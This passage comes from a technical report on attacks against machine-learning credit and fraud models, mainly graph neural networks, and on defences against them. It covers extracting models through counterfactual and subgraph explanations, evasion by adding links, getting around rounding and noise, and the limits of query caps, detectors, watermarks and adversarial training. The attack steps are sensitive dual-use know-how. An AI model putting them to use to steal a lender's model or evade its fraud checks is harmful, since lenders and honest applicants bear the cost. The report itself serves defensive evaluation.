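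The example is also weak evidence about graph-based models, because the published score adds up points for facts about one person. Some of those facts are hard to change quickly, even for someone who knows exactly how many points they earn. Complaints about the new score mention the age of a person's oldest credit card and how long they have lived at their address. By contrast, an applicant can sometimes create a new link in a graph in an afternoon. Banks also combine the score with other data before they decide, so an applicant who knows their total still doesn't know whether a particular bank will accept them.

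SCHUFA's published scoring rule is still unclear to some people. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the German consumer federation vzbv, examines complaints that advice centres received between March and May 2026. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts objected to his score of 695. Others couldn't find out why their rating had fallen. The federation warns that these cases don't show how common such problems are.

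Some people also felt they had to avoid switching banks or phone companies to protect their scores. If enough people did this, a long-held account would become weaker evidence of reliability. A lender that publishes its rule therefore has to watch for changes in honest customers' behaviour as well as for fraud.

### How a counterfactual marks the boundary

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a decision, for example "you would have been approved if your income had been €300 higher". It helps an attacker because it gives a point at or near the decision boundary, which separates the cases the model approves from those it refuses. A refusal alone shows only which side of the boundary one applicant is on.

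In the worked score, the lender refused an applicant who had 0.30 for both features, their own value and their neighbours' mean. Suppose it had added two counterfactuals, one for each feature:

- You would have been approved if your neighbours' mean had been 0.50.
- You would have been approved if your own value had been 0.50.

Someone who has guessed the form of the formula can write $w$ for the weight on the applicant's own value and $c$ for the cut-off. If each counterfactual gives the smallest sufficient change, then:

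$$0.30w + 0.50(1-w) = c$$

$$0.50w + 0.30(1-w) = c$$

The two left-hand sides are equal only if $w$ is 0.5, which makes $c$ 0.40. A single refusal with two counterfactuals has therefore revealed the whole formula. An attacker who saw only approvals and refusals would need about six more attempts to find just the first of these points to within 0.01, by repeatedly halving the range between 0.30 and 0.90.

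The same arithmetic works for any linear model, meaning one that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off. With $d$ features, $d$ suitably different boundary points are enough to recover the boundary. A card-fraud model with 30 features would therefore take 30 counterfactuals, about the same as the 31 exact probabilities needed to copy it. One counterfactual is enough if the lender reports the smallest overall change that would reverse the decision, because the change in each feature is then proportional to that feature's weight. For the applicant in the worked score, that change would be 0.10 in each feature, which shows that the two weights are equal.

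This applies directly to a simple credit scorecard, but much less so to a GNN, because a GNN's decision boundary can curve. Each counterfactual describes the boundary only near one case, so an attacker needs many of them to make a good copy of the model.

Someone who only wants a loan doesn't need a copy of the model, though. A counterfactual explanation about links can be enough, because it lists links that would change the model's answer if added or removed, and an evasion attacker looks for the same thing. *ATEX-CF* (2026) uses this overlap to apply attack methods to the search for explanations. If the lender in the worked score had told the applicant that links to two customers with values of 0.90 would be enough, it would have given away a complete plan for the attack.

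### Stealing a GNN through subgraph explanations

An explanation of a GNN's answer can also be a subgraph, a small set of nodes and links that most influenced that answer. In earlier work, attackers usually received detailed importance scores as well. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025), a paper on stealing GNNs, cites research showing that gradient-based explanations can reveal the model.

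In *Can Subgraph Explanations Be Weaponized to Steal Graph Neural Networks?*, Nimase, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker less information: only a hard label and a list of the nodes and links in the explanation. Their attack, XSTEAL, targets models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules that may be toxic, rather than single nodes in a large graph. None of their eight datasets is financial: five contain molecules, two contain images converted into graphs, and one is artificial.

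The attack looks for boundary pairs, which are two nearly identical graphs that get different answers. It first deletes each link of a graph in turn to see whether the answer changes, which requires no explanations. If no deletion works, the attacker requests an explanation and concentrates on links in or next to the subgraph. It estimates the effect of flipping a link $e$ (adding it if it is missing, or deleting it if it is there) as:

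$$\hat{g}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[y(G_m \oplus e) \neq y_0] - \mathbf{1}[y(G_m) \neq y_0]\right)$$

Here $y_0$ is the model's original answer, $G_m$ is a copy of the graph with a few other links flipped at random, and $G_m \oplus e$ is the same copy with $e$ flipped too. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A high average means that flipping $e$ tends to change the answer. The attacker flips the three most promising links and repeats this until the answer changes or the attack reaches a limit.

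This search needs fewer queries when the attacker has the explanation. A molecule with 18 atoms has 153 possible links, but an explanation containing five atoms reduces the candidates to about 40. With five random copies per link, one round of the search takes about 400 queries instead of 1,530.

The table compares surrogates trained on boundary pairs with surrogates trained on the target model's outputs for randomly chosen graphs. The target was a GCN, and the last column shows the best result from four versions of the attack.

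| Dataset | Training examples | Fidelity, random graphs | Fidelity, XSTEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21 (molecules) | 384 | 60.7% | 92.9% |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 26 | 81.8% | 100.0% |
| PTC_FM (molecules) | 48 | 77.4% | 90.5% |
| Synthie (artificial) | 16 | 39.7% | 51.3% |
| AIDS (molecules) | 280 | 86.8% | 91.1% |
| Letter-low (images) | 122 | 68.6% | 72.3% |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 574 | 94.3% | 96.0% |
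| MNIST (images) | 272 | 53.4% | 55.1% |

The attack's headline gain of 32 points on Tox21 isn't typical. The other gains above ten points all come from surrogates trained on fewer than 50 examples. On the remaining four datasets, the attack gained 1.7 to 4.3 points.

The Tox21 result may also be largely due to the rarity of one of the victim model's answers. Nimase and colleagues tested fidelity on equal numbers of graphs from each class, and their Tox21 percentages are consistent with a test of only 28 graphs. If so, the victim may have returned its rarer answer for only about 14 of the 1,634 graphs set aside for testing. A random sample of 384 graphs would then contain about three such answers, while every boundary pair contains one. Random queries to a fraud model that rarely flags anyone would also return few flags, so boundary pairs could be especially useful against it. But an attacker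 might get much of the same benefit by querying the model about known fraudsters.

The comparison also favours XSTEAL because both surrogates were given the same number of training examples, not the same number of queries. On Tox21, the random attacker needed 384 queries for its 384 examples. XSTEAL's first step alone could have taken about 29,000, because for 1,565 of the attacker's graphs, which have between 18 and 19 links on average, no single link change altered the answer. At one cent per answer, the first attack would cost about $4 and the second at least $290. That is still cheap for a company, but the extra traffic would be much easier to notice.

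The study also does not isolate what the explanations contributed. Adding the explanation-guided search raised average fidelity from 85.2% to 92.7%, but that search used more queries. The researchers tried to run it without explanations and still had no complete results after a week. This supports their claim that explanations save work, but it does not show how closely an attacker could copy the model without them.

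The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee for its estimates of each link's effect, but the guarantee is weak at the settings used. With five random copies, it ensures with 95% confidence only that an estimate is within about 1.2 of the true value, on a scale from −1 to 1. Getting within 0.2 would take about 185 copies per link. The attack can work with rough estimates because it checks every boundary pair against the victim's actual answers.

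Two of its other conditions would be hard to meet in lending. The surrogate came from the same family of architectures as the victim model, and the attacker could submit any graph and get an explanation each time. A loan application would not allow such queries, though a cloud endpoint that accepts links and returns subgraphs might.

Neither Regulation B nor the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling requires a lender to return subgraphs to anyone who sends it an invented graph. So, at least for credit, the conflict between security and legal demands for transparency is narrower than Nimase and colleagues suggest when they present their result.

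### Comparing explanation formats

The main formats reveal quite different things, and a lender can choose between them within the limits of the law.

| Format | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| General reason code | "Risk level of connected accounts" | That links count, but not how much |
| Ranked features | "Connected accounts first, repayment record second" | Which features mattered most for this person |
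| Counterfactual | "Approved if connected accounts had averaged 0.50" | A point at or near the decision boundary |
| Subgraph | "These three accounts and the payments between them" | Which part of the graph the model relied on, and other people's data |

A single applicant learns the least from reason codes, but a client firm may receive thousands of them. A lender that buys scores from a vendor needs reasons for its refusal letters, so the vendor often sends reason codes with the scores. If the client trains a surrogate model, each code gives it an extra label to learn from. The vendor can measure the effect by comparing a surrogate trained only on a client's past decisions with one trained on both the decisions and the codes.

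A ranked list of features reveals much more about the model if the lender includes the size of each feature's effect. In a linear model, an effect is usually the weight multiplied by how far the applicant's value is from a reference value, so anyone who knows both values can calculate the weight. The lender can avoid this by giving only the order, although many rankings together would still narrow down the weights.

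The choice of feature in a counterfactual matters as much as the precision. Applicants who are told that they would have been approved with €500 less debt become safer borrowers if they pay it off, but those who are told that they would have been approved with safer connections can change their connections without becoming more likely to repay. A lender can therefore offer counterfactuals about debts and income and use a general reason code for links, as long as it discloses that links were a main reason for the refusal.

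Subgraphs are best suited to the lender's own investigators, who need to see which accounts are connected and are already allowed to see the data. Sending a subgraph to an applicant would expose information about other customers and the model.

### The cost of withholding explanations

A lender that withholds explanations also makes its own mistakes harder to find. The score CK received suggested very good credit, but the firm's actual assessment had led to her refusal. Without a right to an explanation, she would have had little chance of getting anyone to examine that contradiction.

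Errors in the underlying data are another reason to explain decisions. In a separate statement on scoring, vzbv describes people who reported bad scores based on false or disputed data. A person who doesn't know which data counted can't ask for it to be corrected, though knowing about an error doesn't always get it corrected. One person in the 2026 complaints found that SCHUFA had the wrong length of residence for him, and it offered to correct this only if he paid for an official certificate. Another wrote to ask for information and a correction and got no reply.

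Graph-based models make such errors harder to spot because the mistake may be in a link. For example, someone might get a phone number whose previous owner defaulted on several loans, and a lender that links accounts by phone number might treat the two people as connected. The new owner's own file would look correct. A refusal letter that mentioned a shared phone number would give the new owner something to dispute, without naming the other person or revealing the model's weights. It would also help the lender, which would otherwise keep turning away a good customer.

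A fraud ring would also learn from that letter that the lender links accounts by phone number. But a ring with many accounts could find this out by comparing which ones the lender refuses. An honest applicant with only one refusal can't make that comparison. Withholding the reason would therefore delay the ring somewhat, and could leave the honest applicant with no way to find the error.

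## Choosing limits on queries and outputs

A vendor that sells scores has to return its model's answers, but it can limit how many answers each client gets and how much each answer reveals. It can also look for clients who seem to be copying the model, or mark the model so that it can recognise a copy later. Marking may help the vendor prove ownership after a theft, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model or using the copy to plan an evasion attack. Researchers have tested these controls on graphs of papers, products and authors, and on sets of molecules, but none of the tests described here used financial data.

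### Capping queries

Suppose a vendor allows each client account 1,000 calls a day. The table shows how long some published attacks would take under that limit, using one account or pooling the answers from five.

| Answers needed | One account | Five accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Podhajski and colleagues) | Part of a day | Part of a day |
| 1,724 (Dagger on Physics) | 2 days | 1 day |
| 16,072 (Wu's attack on Physics) | 17 days | 4 days |
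| About 29,000 (first step of XSTEAL on Tox21) | 29 days | 6 days |

One account could collect 100 answers ten times over in a day. To make collecting 100 answers take a year, the vendor would have to allow only about two calls a week, which is useless to a lender with 500 applicants a day. Even a very low cap may not prevent a faithful copy. When Zhao and colleagues cut one attack's budget from 5% of the test set to 2%, the copy's fidelity stayed close to the earlier level on the four graphs they tried.

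A query cap slows down attacks that need tens of thousands of queries, unless the attacker opens more accounts. The vendor can respond by applying one limit to all accounts that share an owner, a payment card or a network address.

Limiting how often a client can score the same person does more to prevent evasion. The soft-label attack by Dai and colleagues could use up to 1,000 queries on a single case, and using all of them would take 334 days at three calls per person per day. But this limit works only if each call refers to a real person. If the endpoint accepts invented accounts, an attacker can submit every variation as a new person.

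A cap can disrupt honest clients on their busiest days. A lender might run out of calls halfway through a promotion and have to turn applicants away or approve them without a score. Basing each client's cap on its usual volume makes this less likely. A cap may be failing if a client uses nearly all its calls every day regardless of season, or if several new clients ask about the same people.

### Returning less in each answer

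Zhao and colleagues tested seven defences that change the answers a GCN returns. The table shows the model's accuracy under each defence and the fidelity of copies made with the CEGA attack at the middle budget (about 250 queries on Cora).

| Defence | Accuracy, Cora | Copy's fidelity, Cora | Accuracy, OGBN-Arxiv | Copy's fidelity, OGBN-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 91.5% | 37.7% | 77.4% |
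| Top label only | 79.6% | 91.9% | 39.5% | 73.5% |
| Probabilities rounded to two bits | 73.3% | 81.3% | 30.2% | 52.6% |
| A little noise | 79.4% | 87.7% | 37.7% | 76.2% |
| More noise | 79.2% | 86.4% | 37.8% | 69.5% |
| Gradient redirection | 79.8% | 89.4% | 38.2% | 72.0% |
| PRADA (a detector) | 40.2% | 40.3% | 37.0% | 15.7% |
| Adaptive misinformation (a detector) | 41.0% | 55.2% | 19.9% | 34.8% |

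Returning only the top label can't lower a model's accuracy, because accuracy depends only on that label. The small differences in the table must come from retraining the model. This defence makes a logistic regression much harder to copy, but it did little to protect these GNNs. In a separate comparison, the choice among three output formats changed fidelity by at most 1.7 percentage points on Cora, but by up to 12.1 on RomanEmpire and 21.0 on Computers, where the victim models were unstable.

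Hard labels can also slow down evasion. If the applicant in the worked score had added only one safe link, they could have seen from a visible score that the plan was working, but would have learned much less from a second refusal. However, hard labels didn't hinder the attacker in the transaction test by Dai and colleagues.

Hiding scores makes the API less useful to clients. A rating agency that combines a graph score with its own, as in the DefaultGNN test, needs more than a yes or no. To judge whether hiding scores is worth this drawback, a vendor can train two surrogates on one client's past queries, one with the scores and one with only the decisions. If both surrogates reproduce the vendor's model about equally well, hiding the scores offers little protection against copying.

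Rounding is a compromise between returning full scores and returning only labels. Two bits allow four values, for example 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If a model gives two classes probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, both become 1/3, and the client can't tell which class scored higher. Such ties probably explain why accuracy fell by six points on Cora and 14 on CiteSeer, another citation graph.

A two-class fraud model avoids these ties because the larger probability always rounds to at least 2/3, but rounding may also protect it less. When Zhao and colleagues tested models that classify whole proteins, rounding cut one attack's fidelity from 92.2% to 16.7% on a six-class dataset, but only from 95.5% to 83.8% on a two-class dataset. The six-class model was right only 24.8% of the time, so its probabilities may have been so similar that rounding made them identical.

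Rounding scores to evenly spaced values works poorly for credit because most default probabilities are low. Applicants with default risks of 1% and 12% would both get a score of 0. Narrow bands for low risks and wide ones for high risks would be more useful to lenders. With either spacing, an attacker can vary one field until the score moves to the next band and learn the exact score at that point. A run of nearly identical queries is therefore a warning that someone is getting around the rounding.

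### Adding noise

A vendor can also add a random number to each output. Zhao and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.20. An attacker can reduce this noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers. Sixteen repeats cut the standard deviation to a quarter, from 0.20 to 0.05. The vendor can prevent this by always giving the same noisy answer to the same query, but training a surrogate on many similar cases still averages out some of the noise.

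Stronger noise changes decisions as well as scores. Podhajski and colleagues found that their attack still worked when they flipped 10% of the labels at random. An honest client would not tolerate that much noise. If a fraud model would normally flag 200 of 10,000 applicants, flipping 10% of its answers would clear 20 of those 200 and flag 980 others, so about 84% of the flags would be wrong.

Gradient redirection replaces random noise with changes designed to misdirect a surrogate's training. It barely reduced copying in most of these tests, and it lowered the model's accuracy from 90.1% to 66.6% on Photo, a graph of Amazon products.

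### Detecting suspicious queries

PRADA looks for attacks by measuring distances between queries, while adaptive misinformation gives misleading answers to queries that look suspicious. Both reduced fidelity far more than the other defences, but they also cut the model's accuracy on Cora to about 40%.

Some copies may have been good despite their low fidelity figures, because Zhao and colleagues compared each copy with the defended model's answers, including the wrong ones. Adaptive misinformation lowered accuracy on Cora by 38 points, so for at least 38% of the papers the original model was right and the defended one was wrong. Even a perfect copy of the original would have agreed with the defended model on at most 62% of papers. The best attack reached 62.0% fidelity, so the defence may have hurt honest users without doing much to stop the theft.

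PRADA's results are more convincing on the six graphs where accuracy stayed within about three points of the undefended model's. On OGBN-Arxiv, accuracy hardly changed but the copy's fidelity fell from 77.4% to 15.7%. On RomanEmpire, however, PRADA cut accuracy from 42.8% to 19.7%. A vendor can't assume its own data will behave like the better cases, but it can first run the detector on past traffic from clients it trusts, without changing any answers, and count the false alarms. Even a low false alarm rate can cause trouble when attackers are rare. If one client in 200 is copying the model and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the vendor will have to investigate about ten false alarms for each attacker.

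*ATOM* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that examines the order of a client's queries. In the paper's setting, the client names a node in a fixed graph and receives a label, much as a lender might send a customer identifier to a vendor. Unlike most lenders, the client can also see the node's neighbours.

ATOM describes each query by averaging what the GNN has calculated for the node and its neighbours. It then adjusts the result by the node's k-core value, which measures how deep the node lies in a densely connected part of the graph. Next, it combines the description with the change since the client's previous query:

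$$x_t = g_t \odot (h_t - h_{t-1}) + (1 - g_t) \odot h_t$$

$h_t$ is the list of numbers that describes query $t$, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. The learned weights $g_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and higher weights put more emphasis on the change from one query to the next. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of a sequence, processes each $x_t$ in turn and helps classify the client as an attacker or a legitimate user. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, adjusts the detection policy.

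Real attack records are scarce, so Cheng and colleagues simulated attacks with three existing methods for choosing informative nodes. They kept only the query sequences that produced a good copy and mixed them with sequences from simulated legitimate users. They report that ATOM outperformed detectors adapted from other kinds of neural network. But a real attacker might choose queries differently. ATOM also assumes that users act independently, so five colluding accounts would appear as five shorter sequences. Zhao and colleagues list detection across users as an open problem, and their tests did not cover attackers who adapt over several steps. Song and colleagues report that Dagger succeeded against both a query monitor and a watermark.

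A detector of unusual queries will not catch a lender or broker that copies the model by querying it only about genuine customers. Detection is more useful at a cloud endpoint, where attackers can choose or invent their queries.

### Distorting answers to unusual graphs

Wen, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, designed a defence for this kind of endpoint. Their system, GraphRP, distorts the model's answers when a submitted graph looks unlike the training data. It leaves the trained parameters alone and adds a learned shift to the numbers at each layer:

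$$\tilde{H}^{(l)} = H^{(l)} + \alpha(G)\,\lambda \tanh(\delta^{(l)}), \qquad \alpha(G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(d-\tau)}}$$

$H^{(l)}$ holds the node descriptions at layer $l$, $\delta^{(l)}$ is the learned shift, and $\lambda$ limits its size. The gate $\alpha(G)$ sets how much of the shift to apply to graph $G$. It depends on $d$, the squared distance between $G$'s structure and the nearest of five typical structures in the training data. With $\gamma = 10$, the gate is 0.5 when $d$ equals the threshold $\tau$, about 0.05 when $d$ is 0.3 below it, and about 0.95 when $d$ is 0.3 above it.

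The structural measures include the number of links per node, how often a node's neighbours link to each other, and eigenvalues, which summarise the graph's overall pattern of connections. During training, GraphRP learns shifts that change the answers to unfamiliar graphs while preserving accuracy on familiar ones.

Wen and colleagues tested GraphRP on models that classify whole graphs, mostly molecules, and measured each copy's accuracy instead of its fidelity. On MUTAG, a set of molecules, GraphRP cut a GraphSAGE copy's accuracy from 76.5% to 60.3%. But GraphSAGE was the weakest surrogate they tried, and the strongest fell from 93.4% to 78.2%, so it was still more accurate when copying the defended model than GraphSAGE was when copying the undefended one. On COLLAB, a set of social networks, accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.5%.

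On the four datasets in the paper's main accuracy comparison, the defence reduced accuracy for honest users by 1.3 to 3.0 percentage points, although the paper's text gives the loss as less than two. Answers took about 8% longer. Up to 6% of ordinary queries also triggered the gate by mistake. At that rate, a lender with 500 applicants a day could get about 30 distorted answers a day.

The researchers tested an attacker who knew about the defence and generated graphs that imitated the structure of the training data. On MUTAG, this raised the GraphSAGE copy's accuracy only from 60.3% to 61.5% with soft labels, and from 57.2% to 58.8% with hard labels. A second table in the paper, for what appears to be the same experiment, instead shows the informed attacker's copies as less accurate than those from the ordinary attack. An attacker could go back to the ordinary attack, so those results are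 weak evidence of how well the defence would hold. In another test, the attacker mixed a tenth of the private training data into the queries, which raised the copy's accuracy to 63.6%.

The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee. It states that the copy's loss on ordinary data exceeds the victim's by at least

$$S - 2M \cdot TV$$

where $S$ measures how much the distortion changes the answers, $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $TV$ measures how different the attack queries are from ordinary ones, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Since $S$ approximates part of a loss, it can't meaningfully exceed $M$, so the guarantee says something only if $TV$ is below one half. But Wen and colleagues report that the gate separates the two kinds of query with an AUC above 0.91, which is possible only if $TV$ is above about 0.57. The guarantee therefore says nothing about the cases where the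 gate works well, and the case for GraphRP has to rest on the experiments.

GraphRP is hard to use for credit mainly because it assumes that attack queries look unfamiliar. A client that asks about real applicants would rarely trigger the gate. GraphRP also doesn't yet score single accounts within a large graph, which remains future work.

Like the false scores in FICO's proposal, this defence can harm innocent people. An honest business with an unusual ownership structure might trigger the gate and be refused credit because of a distorted score. The lender might then give reasons for the refusal that had little to do with the business's risk. Before using the defence, a vendor would need to check which genuine applicants trigger it. A cluster of newcomers or small firms among them would show that it was flagging unfamiliar customers as attackers.

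### Proving that a model is a copy

To watermark a model, the owner trains it to give particular answers to a secret set of inputs. If a suspect model gives the same answers, that is evidence of copying. Zhao and colleagues checked four watermarks on the protected models and on copies made with twelve attacks. The first two columns of numbers are for the Computers graph at the middle query budget.

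| Watermark | Secret answers matched, protected model | Secret answers matched, copies | Median accuracy cost, seven graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorWM | 100% | 59.2% | 3.3 points |
| RandomWM | 100% | 14.7% | 3.9 points |
| SurviveWM | 100% | 10.0% | 0.1 points |
| ImperceptibleWM | 100% | 0.0% | 1.7 points |

The Computers graph has ten classes, so random guessing would match about 10% of the answers. The SurviveWM and RandomWM results are therefore very weak evidence of theft. SurviveWM was also unreliable on the protected models, with a median of 22% across seven graphs.

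A copy can lose the watermark because the attacker trains it on answers to ordinary queries. If none of those queries resembles the secret inputs, the copy is unlikely to learn the secret answers, even if it imitates the rest of the model well.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the tests under conditions close to those in the original watermark papers, to check that their own set-up hadn't affected the results. SurviveWM matched 88.2% of the secret answers on the protected model but a median of 5.9% on copies. BackdoorWM had medians of 70% on copies from Computers and 100% on copies from PubMed, but it scored 0% on CiteSeer and RomanEmpire. An owner should therefore make several copies of its own model and test the watermark on those, because testing only the protected model would miss the most likely failure.

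To fingerprint a model, the owner records features of its normal behaviour and looks for them in the suspected copy. This doesn't require any change to the model, so honest users lose no accuracy. GrOVe, which compares models' internal descriptions of nodes, identified 74.0% of copies and wrongly flagged 0.4% of other models. This is stronger evidence than most of the watermarks provided. But a rival is unlikely to hand over its model's internal descriptions voluntarily, so the owner might need a court order to get them.

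Watermarks can also be hard to check in finance. The owner has to send the secret inputs to the suspect model, but a rival's scoring service may accept only a customer identifier and look up the features and links itself. If a client uses a copy only inside its own business, the owner cannot query it.

A fraud ring has even less reason to reveal its copy. It can use the copy privately to choose which accounts to open and which links to make, then submit applications that contain no trace of the watermark. To stop those applications, the lender needs a model that still classifies them correctly after the ring has made its changes.

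## Training and testing the model as if its design were known

A lender can test whether its model would withstand such changes by attacking it first. It gives a tester the architecture, the parameters, the graph and a description of every defence, limits the tester to changes a fraudster could really make, and counts the bad applications that still get through. A model that does well in this test doesn't depend on secrecy. If the limits are too loose, however, the lender pays to fix weaknesses that nobody can use. A weak model can also look safe if the attack method is poor at finding changes within the limits.

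### Keeping altered applications valid

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the handling of these limits matters. It used four public datasets of loans and card payments, all tables rather than graphs. In the main tests, the attacker knew every parameter of a neural network and could shift each numerical field by up to a tenth of its standard deviation, in ten steps.

Many such shifts produce impossible records. In data from Lending Club, a US online lender, the monthly instalment has to match the loan amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $t$:

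$$\text{instalment} = \frac{L\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}$$

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of about $332. If an attack lowers the loan to $9,000 and leaves the instalment at $332, a simple check will reject the record, because the instalment should be about $299.

Zeng and colleagues compared three ways of handling these rules. Post-hoc filtering lets the attack run without constraints, then discards the invalid records. Projection repairs the record after every step, here by recalculating the instalment, so that the attack continues from a record that obeys the formula. A mask freezes the fields an attacker can't change. For example, a borrower can misstate their income but can't edit a credit bureau's files. The table shows how many altered records were valid and changed the model's decision, averaged over three runs.

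| Data | Filtering afterwards | Projection | Projection and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (loans) | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

With filtering, only about four loans in a test set of roughly 26,800 count as successful attacks on the Lending Club model. With projection and the mask, about 11% of the test set counts, although the model and the size of the permitted shifts are the same. Filtering measured how rarely a careless attack produces a valid record, so its result is weak evidence of how well the model withstands a careful one.

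Using the mask to freeze the fields that the attacker couldn't control raised the Lending Club count, apparently because a larger share of the changed decisions then involved valid records. With projection alone, that share was 73.2%, so the attack must have changed about 2,829 decisions in total, almost exactly as many as with the mask. The invalid records probably broke rules that the projection didn't repair, such as the rule that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total.

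Like the accuracy figures in the test by Dai and colleagues, these counts combine good borrowers newly refused with bad ones newly approved. A lender running its own test should count only the bad borrowers newly approved. It should also separate lies from real changes, because someone who asks for a smaller loan may be a safer customer.

The low counts for the two payment datasets offer limited reassurance, because the test cannot change a category such as card type, while a real fraudster can use another type of card. The data represent such a category as a 1 for the right type and a 0 for each of the others. A shift of at most 0.1 always leaves the original type with the largest value, so the projection restores it.

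How a test handles invalid records can change which model a lender would choose. In a black-box test of three models on IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranked first when the researchers counted invalid records and last when they filtered them out. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, went from last to first.

### Adversarial training

Once a lender has a realistic attack, it can train its model against it. Adversarial training looks for parameters that work well even after the most damaging permitted change:

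$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\tilde{G} \in B(G)} \; L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G}),\, y\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $B(G)$ is the set of altered versions of the data $G$ that the attacker could produce, and $L$ measures the error between the model's answers $f_\theta(\tilde{G})$ and the true outcomes $y$. In each round, the inner step attacks the current model and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the resulting errors. Nobody can search all of $B(G)$, so the inner step uses the worst change that a particular attack can find.

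In the worked score, the inner step would select links to two customers with values of 0.90, which raise the applicant's score to 0.42. The outer step might then cut the weight on neighbours from a half to a quarter, which lowers the score to 0.36 and leads to a refusal. The smaller weight would also make honest applicants' links count for less.

Zeng and colleagues measured the benefit with PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly a model's average precision as it flags more cases, until it has caught every bad one. A random ranking's PR-AUC roughly equals the share of cases that are bad. The table gives the PR-AUC under attack, with projection and the mask.

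| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

About 20% of the Lending Club loans are bad, so a random ranking would score about 0.20. The attack lowered the undefended model's score to 0.105, close to the lowest possible, so it had almost reversed the model's ranking. Adversarial training raised the score under attack to 0.316, slightly above the undefended model's 0.308 without an attack. The training may have taught the model to rely on fields that borrowers can't change. But the attack had only ten steps, and a longer one might have found changes that it missed.

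The simple input check had no effect on the Lending Club model and made the other two models worse. It clips any value more than three standard deviations from the average. An attack that moves each value by a tenth of a standard deviation will rarely push one past that limit, so the check probably altered more genuine but unusual payments than fraudulent ones.

The ensemble averaged the fraud probabilities from a logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network. It did no better than chance on IEEE-CIS, where 3.5% of the payments are fraudulent. Combining models doesn't help much if the same change can fool most of them. On a fourth dataset, the European card payments that Fok and colleagues also used, the ensemble scored best and adversarial training didn't help. However, each test set from that dataset contained only about ten frauds.

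### Redirecting illicit payments

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of training to payment graphs. Each payment is a separate link, even when one account pays another many times, which makes the graph a multigraph. The attacker in the paper knows the model, the graph and the true labels, and can change a payment's receiver while keeping its sender, amount and date.

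The attack gives each payment a probability of being redirected and gives each possible receiver a score. It improves these numbers by following the model's gradients, then draws a set of concrete versions of the graph and keeps the most damaging. To make the result less conspicuous, the researchers added a plausibility term:

$$L' = L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda L_{\text{cycle}}$$

The attack tries to minimize $L'$. $L_{\text{attack}}$ falls as the model makes more mistakes, and $L_{\text{cycle}}$ rises as the number of short cycles (two accounts that pay each other, or three that pass money round in a ring) moves away from the original. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.05 made the attack disturb the cycle counts far less, but increased the model's PR-AUC under attack by less than one percentage point. A bank that watched only the number of short cycles would therefore have gained little.

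One set of experiments used artificial graphs with 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. The model had to recognise eleven patterns, such as cycles or one account paying many others. Its macro PR-AUC, the average over the patterns, fell from 99% to 80% when the attack redirected 10% of the payments. After adversarial training, it was about 88% under the same attack and still close to 99% without an attack. Training against an attack that redirected 0.5% of payments gave almost the full benefit.

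The drop to 80% may exaggerate the damage, because redirecting a payment can destroy the cycle the model is supposed to find. The formula for the attack compares the model's predictions with the original labels. If the researchers scored the results the same way, they would have counted a correct prediction that the cycle was gone as an error.

Heijmans and colleagues also used two IBM datasets of simulated bank payments, which are closer to the real problem and contain 5.1 million and 6.9 million payments. The attacker could redirect only illicit payments, and only to accounts already involved in laundering. Redirecting up to 5% of the illicit payments reduced PR-AUC by less than 5%, while redirecting half of them reduced it by up to a fifth. After adversarial training, the larger attack did only about as much damage as random redirection had done to the original model. Adversarial training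 changed performance without an attack by at most 1.3 percentage points.

This attacker is still much stronger than a real gang. In one dataset, it coordinates 6,357 accounts, which in reality would probably belong to many separate groups. The researchers also tested the defence against the same attack method they had used to train it, so a different method might do more damage.

In a further test, the attacker could redirect anybody's payments to any account. Training against this attack lowered PR-AUC on unaltered data by 2.0 to 6.5 points. On two of the four datasets, the model trained this way did worse than the original unless the attack redirected more than 2% of all payments. A bank may therefore catch less crime if it trains its model against attacks no criminal could carry out.

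### Graphs that link similar borrowers

In *Graph neural networks for credit default prediction* (Journal of Risk Model Validation), Papalamprou and Terzis tested two GNNs, GraphSAGE and GAT, on a graph that links each borrower to the borrowers with the most similar financial and demographic features.

An applicant can change their links in this graph only by changing the features in their application, not by paying or befriending someone. Stating a higher income, for example, changes the applicant's own data and may also give them wealthier neighbours. A tester therefore has to rebuild the links after each change, or the test will miss part of the effect. A fraud ring can also submit several similar applications that become each other's neighbours.

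*Graph neural networks for credit default prediction* tested GNNs by altering their features with the fast gradient sign method and with projected gradient descent, which repeats small shifts and keeps the total within a limit. Attention-based models such as GAT kept more of their predictive power under these attacks. Adversarial training made the models more stable without reducing their performance on unaltered data, and the tuned and trained GNNs outperformed logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting.

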